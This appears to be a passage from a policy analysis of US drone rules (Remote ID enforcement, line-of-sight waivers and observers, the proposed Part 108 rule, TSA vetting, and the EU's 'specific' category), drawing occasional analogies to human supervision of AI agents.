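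If police cannot verify identifiers, a false one could be worse for them than none. The FAA tells police that DiSCVR can help them identify legally flying drones, "so you may rule them out for further investigation". A match shows that the number belongs to a registered drone, but it does not prove that the drone overhead is that drone. Officers could rule out a hostile drone and, if they investigated later, trace it to someone who had nothing to do with it.

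### Broadcasts from restricted airspace

On July 24, 2024, the FAA restricted flights around Indianapolis because of a VIP visit. During the restricted period, the receivers used by ASSURE's researchers picked up broadcasts from two drones, and some of the flying was within a tenth of a nautical mile of the protected site. The researchers suspected that one drone belonged to the police, because it had a clear view of the site and seemed well placed for surveillance. They were more concerned about the other, because its poor view made it unlikely to be part of the security operation. Its pilot was about two blocks away.

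Remote ID is most useful in a case like this, where an officer with access to the data could have walked over and asked both pilots what they were doing. The broadcast could not show whether either pilot had permission, and the researchers had no authorisation records for the event.

The researchers had more information about flights near airports, which they compared with approvals from the FAA's automated system. They matched about 19% of flights to an approval in Columbus, Indiana, 32% in Terre Haute and 53% in Daytona Beach. Some of the other pilots may have had a different kind of permission, so the share of flights that broke the rules could be much lower than the share without a match. Police can now find registrations and automated approvals in one DiSCVR search, which should make it easier to clear lawful pilots, but they would still need to talk to a pilot if no approval appeared.

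Card and colleagues divide troublesome drone operators into the "clueless, careless, or criminal", and pilots who broadcast their positions seem much more likely to be clueless or careless than criminal. GAO likewise suggested in its audit that police could use Remote ID to find and educate people who don't know they are in restricted airspace.

### Arrests and convictions

Before Remote ID, police rarely found the pilot. According to Defense Daily, Los Angeles International Airport documented 205 reports of nearby drones from April 2016 until about when the FAA proposed the rule, and identified and contacted the operator only once. Some of the reports may have been mistaken, but a rate near one in 205 would deter few people and leave Remote ID plenty of room to improve on it.

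Police have become more active. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reports that authorities seized more than 500 drones in roughly the first three weeks of the 2026 World Cup. Conditions for enforcement are nearly ideal at a tournament because police know the times and places in advance and are there in large numbers. The count includes careless pilots as well as any with worse intentions. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes charges against a Texas man who was trying to film a church in Houston.

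For a prosecution to count as evidence in favour of Remote ID, the broadcast must have led investigators to the pilot before anything else did. Police also find pilots through witnesses, security cameras, online videos and the drone itself if it crashes. Several recent cases could have gone either way:

- A pilot pleaded guilty to flying near the airport in Charlotte, North Carolina. Ryan (2026), in *Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport*, reports that the flight began in a public observation park between two active runways, where anyone could have seen the pilot.

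- Prosecutors charged a 24-year-old man with repeatedly flying in restricted airspace around two Dallas airports, according to Rowe (2026), in *Dallas man faces 8 years in prison for unauthorized airport drone flights*. Repeated flights give investigators more chances, whatever method they use.

- In Virginia, a woman's fight against a drone that was stalking her led to a conviction, as Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) describes. This was clearly deliberate misuse, unlike many airspace violations.

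It is unclear how much Remote ID contributed to any of these cases, so they don't establish that it works against deliberate offenders.

A case near Washington suggests that Remote ID sometimes fails to lead police to the people flying a drone. On October 29, 2026, a drone in restricted airspace disrupted operations at Reagan National Airport. Almost three weeks later, the FBI was still looking for the people reportedly seen flying it from a marina (Egitto, 2026, *FBI seeking suspects accused of flying drone near DCA*). If the drone had been broadcasting a registered number and someone had recorded it, the FBI would probably have had a name within days, even under the old 48-hour process. Perhaps the drone was not broadcasting, no receiver saved the message, or the number did not lead to the right person.

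GAO examined whether police could use Remote ID, and ASSURE examined ordinary drone traffic, but neither estimated whether misuse fell. ASSURE noted that few studies had fully assessed even its technical capabilities. Better evidence would come from a study that separated the effect of Remote ID from other changes. Such a study would be hard to do because Remote ID, like the line-of-sight rule, took effect nationwide, leaving no comparison group, and police were acquiring better detection equipment in the same years.

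The gradual spread of DiSCVR might allow a better test. Researchers could compare regions whose fusion centers already have the tool with regions still waiting for it, measuring the share of reported drone incidents in which police identified the pilot. They would have to account for the fact that the first regions to join may have had the most drone trouble or been hosting World Cup matches. They would also need separate data on smuggling or stalking to find out whether the threat of being caught deters anyone.

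### What the rule costs lawful flyers

The FAA estimated the rule's net cost at about $227 million over ten years, in present value at a 3% discount rate, or $26.6 million a year. With about 2.2 million drones in the country in 2021, that is roughly $12 per drone per year. Manufacturers, drone owners, the clubs and schools that apply for exempt areas, and the FAA bear the costs. The original proposal, with its internet requirement, would have cost about $582 million.

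As for benefits, the FAA counted only $3.6 million in savings over the ten years, from staff spending less time investigating drone incidents. It also expected safety and security benefits but did not put a dollar value on them, so the case for the rule depends on preventing harms that are hard to estimate.

Remote ID would not have to prevent many serious incidents to justify its cost. In December 2018, drone sightings at London's Gatwick Airport led to the cancellation of hundreds of flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers. If the disruption cost each passenger $190, preventing one such incident a year would cover the annual cost of Remote ID. However, Remote ID may not be able to stop an incident of this kind. Police might find a careless pilot in time, but someone who meant to close an airport would presumably not broadcast their position.

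### The privacy challenge

Lawful pilots also give up some privacy, which the FAA's cost figures do not include. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can see where the pilot is standing, so a stranger who dislikes drones can approach them. The rule allows for a temporary "session ID" in place of the serial number, which would make it harder for the public to recognise the same drone across flights. It would not hide the pilot's position, however, and GAO's 2024 audit described it as an option operators might have in the future.

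In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Tyler Brennan, who ran a shop for drone-racing enthusiasts, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule. Brennan argued that Remote ID amounted to constant tracking without a warrant, which violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Brennan also objected to how the FAA had made the rule.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the challenge in July 2022. It reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, where they have no reasonable expectation that the location of the drone or its operator will stay private during the flight. The broadcast stops when the flight ends and does not include the pilot's name.

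The court's decision covered only the rule as written. Brennan had also warned that police might use the broadcasts to track pilots over long periods or locate them in their homes. The court did not decide whether such uses would be lawful, because Brennan had not shown that they had happened or were about to. They would be more practical with permanent receivers that store every message and a registry that police can search in minutes than they were in 2022. These improvements would make Remote ID better at finding offenders, but they would also strengthen a future privacy challenge.

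## What did line-of-sight waivers require, and what did they cost?

An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight has to tell the FAA much more than a Remote ID broadcast contains, including who will fly, how they will avoid other aircraft and what the drone will do if it loses contact. Between 2020 and 2024, operators in the FAA's partnership programmes who had permission to fly out of sight still posted people to watch the sky on nearly all their flights, so they gained range but saved little labour. Since then, operators have relied more on technology and on flying low. Even a spotless record among waiver holders would be little evidence about offenders, because offenders have no reason to apply.

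### Applying for a waiver

Companies, public agencies and individuals can apply for a waiver through an FAA website. Each application names a "responsible person" who answers to the agency for the flights. Under the FAA's instructions, this person does not have to be a pilot and may represent an organisation, but must keep records, such as a list of pilots, and show them to the agency on request.

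The regulation, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, requires a complete description of the operation and a justification showing that it can be done safely. To fly a drone out of sight, an applicant mainly needs a substitute for the pilot's eyesight. FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* mention radar tracking and onboard systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. The amount of evidence required depends on the request. In its 2016 explanation of the rules, reprinted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver*, the FAA said it would expect much more data for flights over a busy city than over empty country.

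FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, the agency's guide for applicants, lists the details to include: where and how high the drone will fly, what will keep it inside that area, how the crew will secure any load, and how the operator will train and test pilots. The list does not include criminal records. The FAA is judging whether the flight would be safe, so an applicant with a sound plan and bad intentions could in principle get a waiver.

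The FAA tries to decide on waiver applications within 90 days. It turns down those that fail to identify the hazards or to propose ways to reduce them, and it cancels an application if the applicant leaves a question unanswered for 30 days. GAO interviewed 15 industry stakeholders for its 2023 audit, and more than half said that the FAA had not clearly communicated what it was looking for. Some described long reviews and conflicting information from different FAA offices.

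### One company's conditions

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Unmanned Vehicle Technologies, a company in Fayetteville, Arkansas, sets 32 conditions on flights between May 2025 and June 2028. It lets the company fly out of sight, and also over people and moving vehicles.

The company can avoid other aircraft in two ways. One is to stay close to the ground or a structure, which the FAA calls shielding. The drone must fly no higher than 100 feet, or no more than 100 feet above an object within 100 feet of it. Both distances rise to 200 feet around critical infrastructure. Other aircraft rarely fly this close to buildings and towers, and the company needs no observers for these flights.

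The other way is to fly at up to 400 feet with enough visual observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around the drone at all times. The observers look for other aircraft and don't have to see the drone itself. The company must train them and document the training. They must have a hands-free link to the pilot that lets both sides speak at once, and a backup.

A long flight can require several of those observers. If a drone follows a ten-mile pipeline and each observer can spot aircraft three miles away, the company would need three observers, at about miles one, five and nine. With the pilot, that makes four people for one drone, a supervision ratio of four. An ordinary flight within sight needs a ratio of only one, so permission to fly out of sight can increase the human attention that a flight takes. The company could do without the observers by keeping the drone below 100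 feet, if the drone can do the job from that height.

Many of the other conditions are meant to prevent or handle problems during a flight. The pilot must survey the site, plan the route in advance and set a software boundary around the area. If the drone loses its control link, it must follow a predetermined route to regain contact. The drone needs lights visible for one mile by day and three miles at night. The crew must monitor a receiver for ADS-B, a radio signal that many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position.

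The company may use only the make and model of drone named in its application, and it may not modify the design without asking the FAA again. It must log all maintenance and then test-fly the drone within sight, under the ordinary rules. These conditions suit a machine that stays the same for years, but they would be awkward for an AI agent if its provider updated the model every few weeks.

One condition requires the pilot to be in the continental United States. The pilot of a drone in Arkansas could therefore be in Oregon, so the waiver loses a useful side effect of the line-of-sight rule, which kept the pilot near the scene. In exchange, the FAA gets better records. The drone must have built-in Remote ID, and the responsible person must keep current lists of pilots, by name and certificate number, and of drones, by registration number. This is probably better than having the pilot nearby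 for tracing a lawful operator, but a smuggler would never supply the lists.

The FAA can cancel the waiver at any time, and breaking any condition is enough reason. The company therefore risks losing the waiver as well as being fined, which raises F, the penalty for being caught. This added penalty doesn't apply to someone who flies out of sight without a waiver.

### Why paid delivery needed an air carrier certificate

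A waiver was not enough for a company that wanted to sell drone deliveries. As Rupprecht Law points out, section 107.205 does not let the FAA waive the line-of-sight rule for carrying someone else's property for pay. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Drone Express, a company in Dayton, Ohio, allows it to fly out of sight in daylight and deliver a payload, but not to charge for carrying other people's goods on those flights.

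To do that, a company needed an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules that also cover charter and commuter airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, examined these certificates in a report dated June 30, 2025. According to McNabb (2025), *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, the inspector general found that the average wait for a drone company had fallen from 2.5 years to between six and eight months. The FAA had issued only six of these certificates to companies delivering packages. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), a strategy paper, puts the total at seven.

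The shorter wait is a big improvement, but the early applicants went two and a half years without the income they were applying to earn. A large company can afford this far more easily than a start-up can. Only lawful businesses bear this cost, since a smuggler can start on the first day.

### Observers on nearly every flight

The same audit has the best evidence on what operators did once they had permission. Much of it comes from BEYOND, a programme that the FAA began in October 2020 to work out how drones could fly out of sight routinely. By the time of the audit, its eight lead participants had logged more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, and fewer than 763 of those, or about 2%, took place without a visual observer. According to McNabb, operators in the FAA's other partnership programmes made about 80,000 BVLOS flights, all with observers.

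The programme's goals were modest. One was for each lead participant to make eight flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) without an observer in a single month, and then increase that number. Three of the eight lead participants partly met this goal. Only one participant reached what the audit considered scalable flights without observers.

Errors in the FAA's data could make the 2% figure for flights without observers too low. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* describes an operator that said none of its flights had observers, although the FAA's data listed observers on all of them. Two of the eight participants made 95% of the BVLOS flights, or about 42,000. Correcting the error would raise the share without observers to 7% at most if the operator worked with any of the other six, but the true share could be far higher if it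 worked with one of the two largest.

The waiver conditions were only one obstacle. All the participants cited technological problems and the lack of a traffic management system for drones, meaning services that let operators share their flight plans and avoid each other. Removing the observer requirement without a reliable substitute would have made flights cheaper but possibly more dangerous. In July 2024, when traffic management services were available in North Texas, the FAA allowed several companies to fly drones out of sight in the same airspace for the first time.

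Several lead participants said that observers undermined the cost-effectiveness of flying out of sight. The audit coverage gives no dollar figures, but if everyone on the crew earns the same, dropping the only observer from a crew of two halves the labour cost, and dropping three observers from a crew of four cuts it by three quarters. Observers would therefore account for at least half of the labour cost of any flight that required them, and often more. The drone, paperwork and maintenance are additional costs with or without observers.

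The larger loss may be the flights that nobody made because they would have cost too much. The FAA is poorly placed to estimate this loss because it stopped collecting data on the social and economic benefits of drone flights, even though measuring them was one of BEYOND's goals.

### Faster approvals since 2025

Police departments were among the first to fly without an observer. Many want to run "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a pilot at a desk sends a drone to an emergency call before officers arrive. At first, departments often had to post someone on a roof to watch the flight. Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders* reports that the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission at the end of 2024 to fly without that person, which let them cover a larger area with fewer staff.

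In April 2025 the FAA introduced a quicker process for public safety agencies. Agencies apply by email using standard checklists, and the FAA cleared several of the first applications within two or three days, according to DroneXL (2026). Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* reports that some earlier approvals had taken "up to several months". The new waivers last four years. About 87% of applicants choose a version that keeps the drone below 200 feet or a short distance above rooftops and other obstructions. The other 13% have FAA-accepted technology for detecting aircraft and can fly at up to 400 feet.

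Approvals rose quickly. More than 1,000 agencies received these waivers between April 2025 and February 2026, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The FAA had granted 976 waivers for first-responder programmes in the previous seven years. By late November 2026, its public list had 1,600 entries.

Other operators have also moved towards technology. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that most BVLOS waivers relied on ADS-B receivers to detect other aircraft. These receivers miss any aircraft that doesn't broadcast, and gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters often don't have to, so private pilots' groups want drones to carry a second type of sensor. Drone companies object that the added weight would make a collision more dangerous.

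A person still has to pay attention on these flights. The Drone Express waiver allows a detection system to replace observers outdoors, but the pilot or an "electronic observer" must monitor it. The fast police waiver assumes one pilot per drone. These waivers reduce the number of people supervising each drone from two or more to about one. Reducing it further requires one pilot to fly several drones. The FAA has approved this for some delivery and farming companies but still reviews it case by case for the police, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. DroneXL counts 14 public safety agencies with such permission as of March 2026.

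The FAA is also speeding up its reviews of ordinary Part 107 waivers. A presidential order of June 2025 told the agency to start using AI to help with them, and its 2026 strategy paper says it has begun. *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing*, by Evans, a columnist on drone certification, notes that FAA policy requires a person to check the AI's output. Evans worries that a system trained on past decisions will favour applications that resemble the ones the FAA approved. The FAA plans to keep issuing waivers until it has a final rule for routine flights out of sight.

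The claim that operators with waivers still needed a visual observer is well supported for 2020 to 2024 but much weaker now. The technology changed, and the FAA became willing to write one set of standard conditions for many similar operators. Police departments also had an easier case to make than most operators, because many of them fly low over a single city.

### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of BVLOS permissions range from fewer than 200 to more than 26,000, because they measure different things.

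The inspector general counted 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, held by 134 operators. AUVSI, the drone industry's main trade association, counted 203 in 2024 alone, out of 809 Part 107 waivers of all kinds. Its president, Michael Robbins, gives these figures in *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article urging the government to replace waivers with a general rule. AUVSI's count for one year is higher than the inspector general's for all years, partly because it includes November and December. The audit may also have left out waivers that had expired or that the FAA had replaced. The FAA often replaces waivers. The Unmanned Vehicle Technologies waiver superseded four earlier ones, three of them with 2024 numbers, so a count of documents could include the same company several times in a year.

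The audit also reported that BVLOS "approvals" rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These were probably flights. Commercial UAV News took them to be waivers, which is impossible if the FAA had issued only 190 waivers by late 2024. The audit projected that the figure would pass one million by 2027, and a million separate permits would be nearly one for every commercial drone in the country. A total of 26,870 flights in a year fits well with the roughly 125,000 BVLOS flights that the partnership programmes recorded over several years.

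| Figure | Source | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | Inspector general, via McNabb | BVLOS waivers under Part 107, up to October 2024 |
| 203 | AUVSI, in Inside Unmanned Systems | BVLOS waivers under Part 107 in 2024, including replacements |
| 26,870 | Inspector general, via Unmanned Airspace | BVLOS flights in 2023 |
| 976 | FAA, via EFF | First-responder waivers, 2018 to April 2025 |
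| Over 1,000 | GAO | BVLOS waivers of any holder, up to December 2025 |
| 1,600 | FAA | Public safety waivers under the 2025 process, up to November 2026 |

These figures should not be added together, because GAO's count includes public safety organisations and so probably overlaps with the police figures. A waiver also doesn't mean that its holder is flying, since many of the police departments with waivers have not started a programme.

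AUVSI estimates that the FAA approved 19% of waiver applications in 2024, up from 9% in 2023. With 809 approvals, that implies about 4,300 applications. The rate seems to cover all Part 107 waivers, so the rate for BVLOS waivers could be higher or lower. It may also overstate how strict the FAA was. According to Evans, FAA data show that many applications are two sentences long or less. These fail because they contain no safety case, and the applicants can submit a better application later.

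### Who asks for permission

A waiver applicant gives the FAA a name and physical address, describes the planned flights, and agrees to keep records for inspection. Police departments and pipeline companies don't mind doing this. Of the 25 entries on one page of *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, the FAA's public list of holders, 15 are for waivers that cover line of sight. Eleven of these went to police and fire departments or other local bodies, three to companies, including Amazon, and one to a named individual. The page gives an idea of who applies, though it is not a random sample.

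The FAA then selects among those who apply. For a newer waiver under section 927 of a 2024 aviation law, it asks for the applicant's flight history along with manuals, a training programme and a risk analysis. An applicant with a good flight history is more likely to fly safely in future, whatever conditions the FAA attaches.

This makes the record of waiver flights nearly useless for predicting what offenders would do. Suppose one drone owner in 1,000 is willing to smuggle, and none of those willing owners applies for a waiver. There will be no smuggling on waiver flights, whether the FAA attaches 32 conditions or none. The same problem would affect the record of any scheme that gave vetted users special access to AI models.

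Operators who seek approval still sometimes break its conditions. An audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), from the early days of drone permits, describes an approved operator who regularly flew at night, which its permit did not allow. One FAA office had received reports of the flights, but it did not routinely analyse such reports and never passed them to staff in the field. Someone therefore needs to check compliance, even among operators who have identified themselves to the regulator. Holders of the fast police waiver must report incidents, but they don't have to send the FAA routine reports of their flights.

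An FAA waiver also doesn't settle whether a drone's use is proper, only whether the flight is safe for other aircraft and people on the ground. EFF worries that police drones can film back yards and look through windows, and it cites leaked footage from San Francisco police drones that filmed innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. Local governments have to control how police use drones. California requires police to give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones, and the police in Chula Vista, who started the first of these programmes, publish a map of every flight.

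Researchers could learn more by comparing operators whose waiver applications the FAA narrowly approved with those it narrowly refused. The FAA refuses many applications because of paperwork, so the two groups might be much alike, and a difference in their later accidents would suggest that the waiver conditions matter. But the study would include only operators who applied to the FAA, so it could measure the effect on accidents and carelessness but not on smuggling.

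## What would replace line of sight under the proposed US rule?

Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for routine flights out of sight, would replace the person watching the drone with onboard equipment, data services and staff who oversee automated flights from a distance. Most of its provisions are meant to prevent collisions. It would do more about misuse than the line-of-sight rule does, mainly because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would check the backgrounds of the people running the flights. As with waivers, though, the checks would apply only to operators who ask for approval.

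The proposal is not yet law. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that White House reviewers have had the final version since July 10, 2026, and that the FAA missed Congress's deadline of December 7. That day, the trade association AUVSI called for the rule to be published immediately, saying that operators had built their plans around the timeline. The FAA could still change any of the details, and nobody has flown under the rule yet.

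### Approving an organisation

Under Part 107, legal responsibility for a flight falls on an individual, even one flying for a company, as DRONELIFE points out. Part 108 would shift it to the operator, usually a company or public agency, which would need either a permit or a certificate. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency could issue permits promptly for lower-risk work, with limits on the weight and number of drones. Permits would come in eight categories, including package delivery, farming, surveying, public safety and recreation. Operators with larger fleets, or heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate. The FAA would review these operators thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards.

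The FAA would approve an area where each operator could fly. The operator would give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day, and the sites for take-off, landing and loading. It would also have to control access to the sites it flies from. Flights would generally stay at or below 400 feet. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the Part 107 limit. Manufacturers would test the drones against industry standards, and the drones would not need the usual FAA airworthiness certificate.

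A certificate holder would have to fill two positions. The operations supervisor would be responsible for safety, security and staff training across the organisation. Flight coordinators would oversee flights and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the drone pilot training company Pilot Institute, says coordinators would need at least five hours' supervised experience with the model of drone they use.

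The FAA would therefore rely on the company to judge whether its staff are competent. This would make it much easier to run a large fleet, but a bad training programme could affect every flight the company makes.

The proposed rule also favours large operators, because a safety management system costs a company with three drones far more per flight than a company with 300. In its review of the public comments, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the burden on small operators and public safety agencies among the main complaints. Industry groups also asked for a simpler route to approval for operators that had already flown safely under waivers.

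### What would take over from the person watching

A pilot who keeps a drone in sight does several jobs at once, and the proposal divides them among machines, companies and office staff.

| What the person near the drone does now | What would do it under Part 108 |
|---|---|
| Knows where the drone is and how high | Continuous position tracking, with records |
| Spots crewed aircraft and keeps clear | Equipment that picks up other aircraft's broadcasts and avoids them automatically |
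| Keeps clear of other drones | A data service that keeps their routes apart |
| Protects people on the ground | Approved flight areas, stricter limits where more people live, and a ban on flying over large open-air gatherings |
| Notices a problem and takes over | Automated flight and procedures for lost contact, with a flight coordinator who can intervene |
| Answers for the flight | The operator, through its operations supervisor |
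| Stands close enough for police to find | Nothing directly, though Remote ID and flight records would help trace the operator |

The data services are the newest part of the proposed replacement for line of sight. The FAA would approve and regulate the companies that provide them, and a drone operator could also act as its own provider. A service can keep planned routes apart and check that each drone stays on its route. GAO notes that the FAA said in the proposal it had learned from the North Texas trial that the industry could effectively govern many aspects of such a system itself.

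The services would do less for crewed aircraft. An analysis by EAA, an association of light-aircraft owners and builders, calls the system "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and says it does not work with air traffic control's technology (quoted in General Aviation News, 2025). The drones would not broadcast their positions by ADS-B, the system many crewed aircraft use. FAA officials told GAO that broadcasts from so many drones could saturate the frequencies.

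Part 108 could also reduce the human attention each flight gets. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once. If one coordinator oversaw ten, the supervision ratio would be 0.1, compared with at least 1 under the line-of-sight rule. The ratio would be similar, at 0.13, for someone who spends a working day supervising 60 hours of AI agent work.

The low ratio is easier to defend for drones than for agents. A drone can measure its distance from another aircraft, so it can recognise most emergencies without a person, and it usually has a safe response, such as landing or flying home. An agent's errors are harder to write a test for, and stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records could do more damage than letting it finish.

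According to DLA Piper, some operators read the proposal as effectively ruling out direct manual control, because coordinators would give high-level commands to an automated system. They argued that this would remove a human safeguard and ground operations that depend on skilled pilots. The restriction might also make misuse slightly harder. An employee who could only choose among approved routes would have more difficulty flying a drone into a crowd, unless they could also change the software.

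### Which aircraft must give way

Right of way has been the main dispute. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed it, according to the FAA notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the subject for public comment in January.

Under Part 107, drones must give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would still have to yield if the crewed aircraft:

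- was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative;
- was taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- was in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C); or
- was over the most densely populated areas.

The equipment requirements follow a similar pattern. Drones would need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. If a glider without ADS-B met a delivery drone at 300 feet over farmland, the drone might have no means of detecting it. The glider's pilot would have to give way to the drone but probably could not see it, because drones are hard to spot from the air.

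Pilots' groups find this unacceptable. AOPA (2025), which represents private pilots, wants right of way to keep depending on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and wants drones to be able to detect every aircraft, broadcasting or not. Jim McClay, its director of regulatory affairs, called the proposal "a radical departure from traffic deconfliction norms" and said the FAA wanted to save drone operators money.

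Helicopter operators also object that drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft within 50 feet of structures such as power lines, with looser requirements for detecting those aircraft. VAI's *Part 108* reports that a small sample of the helicopter association's members flew more than 25,000 hours a year that close to structures, where crews have to fly to inspect and repair power lines.

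According to JustHelicopters, the drone industry argues that yielding to all aircraft limits where drones can usefully fly, especially near infrastructure and in places with few crewed aircraft. Many commenters said that the technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position was too expensive and of unproven value. Some thought the only workable solution was to require all crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but left it out of the proposal because of the cost to pilots.

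GAO's February 2026 report supports part of each side's case. Its interviewees said that ADS-B was the most effective way for drones to detect aircraft that broadcast, sometimes from a few miles away, although hills can block the signal at low altitude. Every method of detecting aircraft that don't broadcast had weaknesses. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, and cloud can hamper them. Microphones pick up wind and highway traffic, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. These weaknesses support the drone companies' argument that detecting everything is difficult.

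But the cheap beacon that would let a glider keep its right of way was not on the market either. The FAA had written a standard for a simple beacon, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. In government tests of portable ADS-B devices, the signal weakened depending on the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could compound. In its January notice, the FAA was still asking which devices existed and how soon others could reach the market.

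A duty to give way prevents collisions only if the pilot who must yield can detect the other aircraft. For now, giving drones priority over aircraft that don't broadcast their position would often determine who was at fault without making a collision less likely. AOPA has the stronger argument on safety, though its solution would make drones heavier and more expensive. The anti-collision lights that Part 108 would require on drones should help pilots somewhat. NAAA, the crop-dusters' association, had been asking for them for 12 years.

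Past collisions give little guidance on how large the danger would be. Federal accident investigators told GAO that they had opened 37 drone investigations in the United States since 2006, and that five involved a mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft. The number of collisions is low, but nearly all drones had to stay in sight for most of that period.

In the long run, the FAA wants every aircraft to share its position electronically, using a new technology that lets drones and other aircraft communicate with each other. GAO found that the agency had not set clear roles or technical milestones for doing this. One FAA timeline for drone detection runs to 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA fill these gaps, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

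The dispute also resembles the one over Remote ID. Some private pilots don't want to broadcast ADS-B because the authorities could use the signal to enforce noise rules. Congress has partly addressed this concern by forbidding the FAA to open a non-criminal investigation based only on ADS-B data. Remote ID's critics might have been easier to satisfy if Congress had set a similar limit on the use of Remote ID data.

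### The parts aimed at misuse

TSA would vet operations supervisors, flight coordinators and some other staff. The most thorough check, called a level 3 security threat assessment, can cover terrorism and other watchlists, immigration status, and a fingerprint-based criminal record search. Commercial UAV News reports that certain crimes would disqualify a person if the conviction or release from prison was recent enough. Applicants would pay for the check and could challenge the result. The FAA could then refuse or revoke an operator's certificate based on these assessments, according to *Securing the Skies*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Delivery companies would also need a security programme from TSA.

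TSA says it is concerned that "an individual with bad intent" in one of these jobs could do great harm. Someone with bad intent might misuse a drone by joining an operator, taking over an operator's drone from outside, or flying their own, and the proposal treats these routes very differently.

Vetting makes the first route harder. It is most justified for the heaviest drones, since a half-ton aircraft can carry a far more dangerous load than a hobbyist's camera drone. A record check won't find someone who has never been caught, but the operator's own rules and records would make it harder for that person to act unnoticed.

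Cybersecurity duties address the second route. Operators would have to protect their networks and devices from intruders, restrict access to their buildings, and report any security breach that caused them to lose control of a drone. Manufacturers would have to protect drones against deliberate electronic interference. Part 107 has no comparable duties, but they were less necessary under it. When each drone has a pilot standing nearby, an attacker who takes over one control station gets only one drone, while breaking into a fleet's control system might give an attacker dozens. Some of these measures therefore offset a risk from flying without a nearby pilot, and they should not count as a net gain against misuse.

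The third route would stay open, because a smuggler could still buy a small drone and fly it over a prison fence without a permit, a background check or a flight coordinator. Part 108 might even make the smuggler harder to notice. A drone with no pilot nearby now usually means that someone is breaking the line-of-sight rule or has a waiver, but once flights out of sight are routine, it will often be making an ordinary delivery.

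Better records could outweigh this. Operators would have to keep each flight's time, path and purpose, the drone's registration number, and the names of the staff assigned to it. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that companies would need a main base in the United States and a physical address where the FAA could contact them. A detective investigating a Saturday night delivery to a prison could ask the approved operators in the area for their flight records and rule out their drones. The FAA gave up a similar source of records when it dropped the internet requirement from Remote ID. But the operators' records would cover only Part 108 flights, so they would help clear lawful operators more than identify the smuggler.

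For that to work, police would need to get the records quickly, and the FAA's fact sheet describes no direct police access to them. Police would also still have to detect the smuggler's drone.

The security requirements may take longer to settle than the flight rules. The FAA and TSA proposed both together but planned to issue separate final rules at the same time, according to the proposal's preamble (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2025). In September 2026, TSA was still arranging technical discussions with the industry about how operators' existing security practices could help them comply (McNabb, 2026, *TSA Seeks Drone Industry Input on Security Requirements for Part 108 BVLOS*).

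### Europe's "specific" category

The European Union has regulated drones by risk since the end of 2020, under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which sets out three categories. "Open" flights are low-risk and stay within sight, and the pilot does not need permission for each one. "Certified" operations, such as carrying passengers, face rules closer to those for airlines. Most flights out of sight belong to the "specific" category in between.

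For a specific operation, the operator normally assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, often using a standard method called SORA. The national aviation authority then decides whether the operator's precautions match the risk. An operator with a common, fairly safe plan can skip this by declaring that it will follow a standard scenario. One such scenario allows flights out of sight over a controlled, sparsely populated area, up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two with observers. An organisation that has shown it can manage risk well can get a certificate that lets it approve some of its own operations.

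The last option is closest to Part 108, because the authority mainly judges the organisation. The standard scenario is more restrictive, since it keeps the pilot fairly close and still uses observers to extend the range, much like the older American waivers.

Europe also has a different approach to aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Drones must avoid crewed aircraft, but countries can designate zones for drone traffic, called U-space, where crewed aircraft without air traffic control service must make themselves electronically visible. Pilots therefore pay for equipment only where drone traffic justifies it, which looks like a sensible compromise between AOPA's position and a nationwide requirement to broadcast.

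The European system provides weaker evidence on preventing misuse. SORA covers safety but not privacy or most security questions. Operators in the specific category must guard against unauthorised access, but the regulation has no general equivalent to TSA's background checks. European accident records could help show whether the approval of organisations keeps flights safe, but not whether vetting an operator's staff prevents crime.

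## What would it mean to require a human supervisor for an AI agent?

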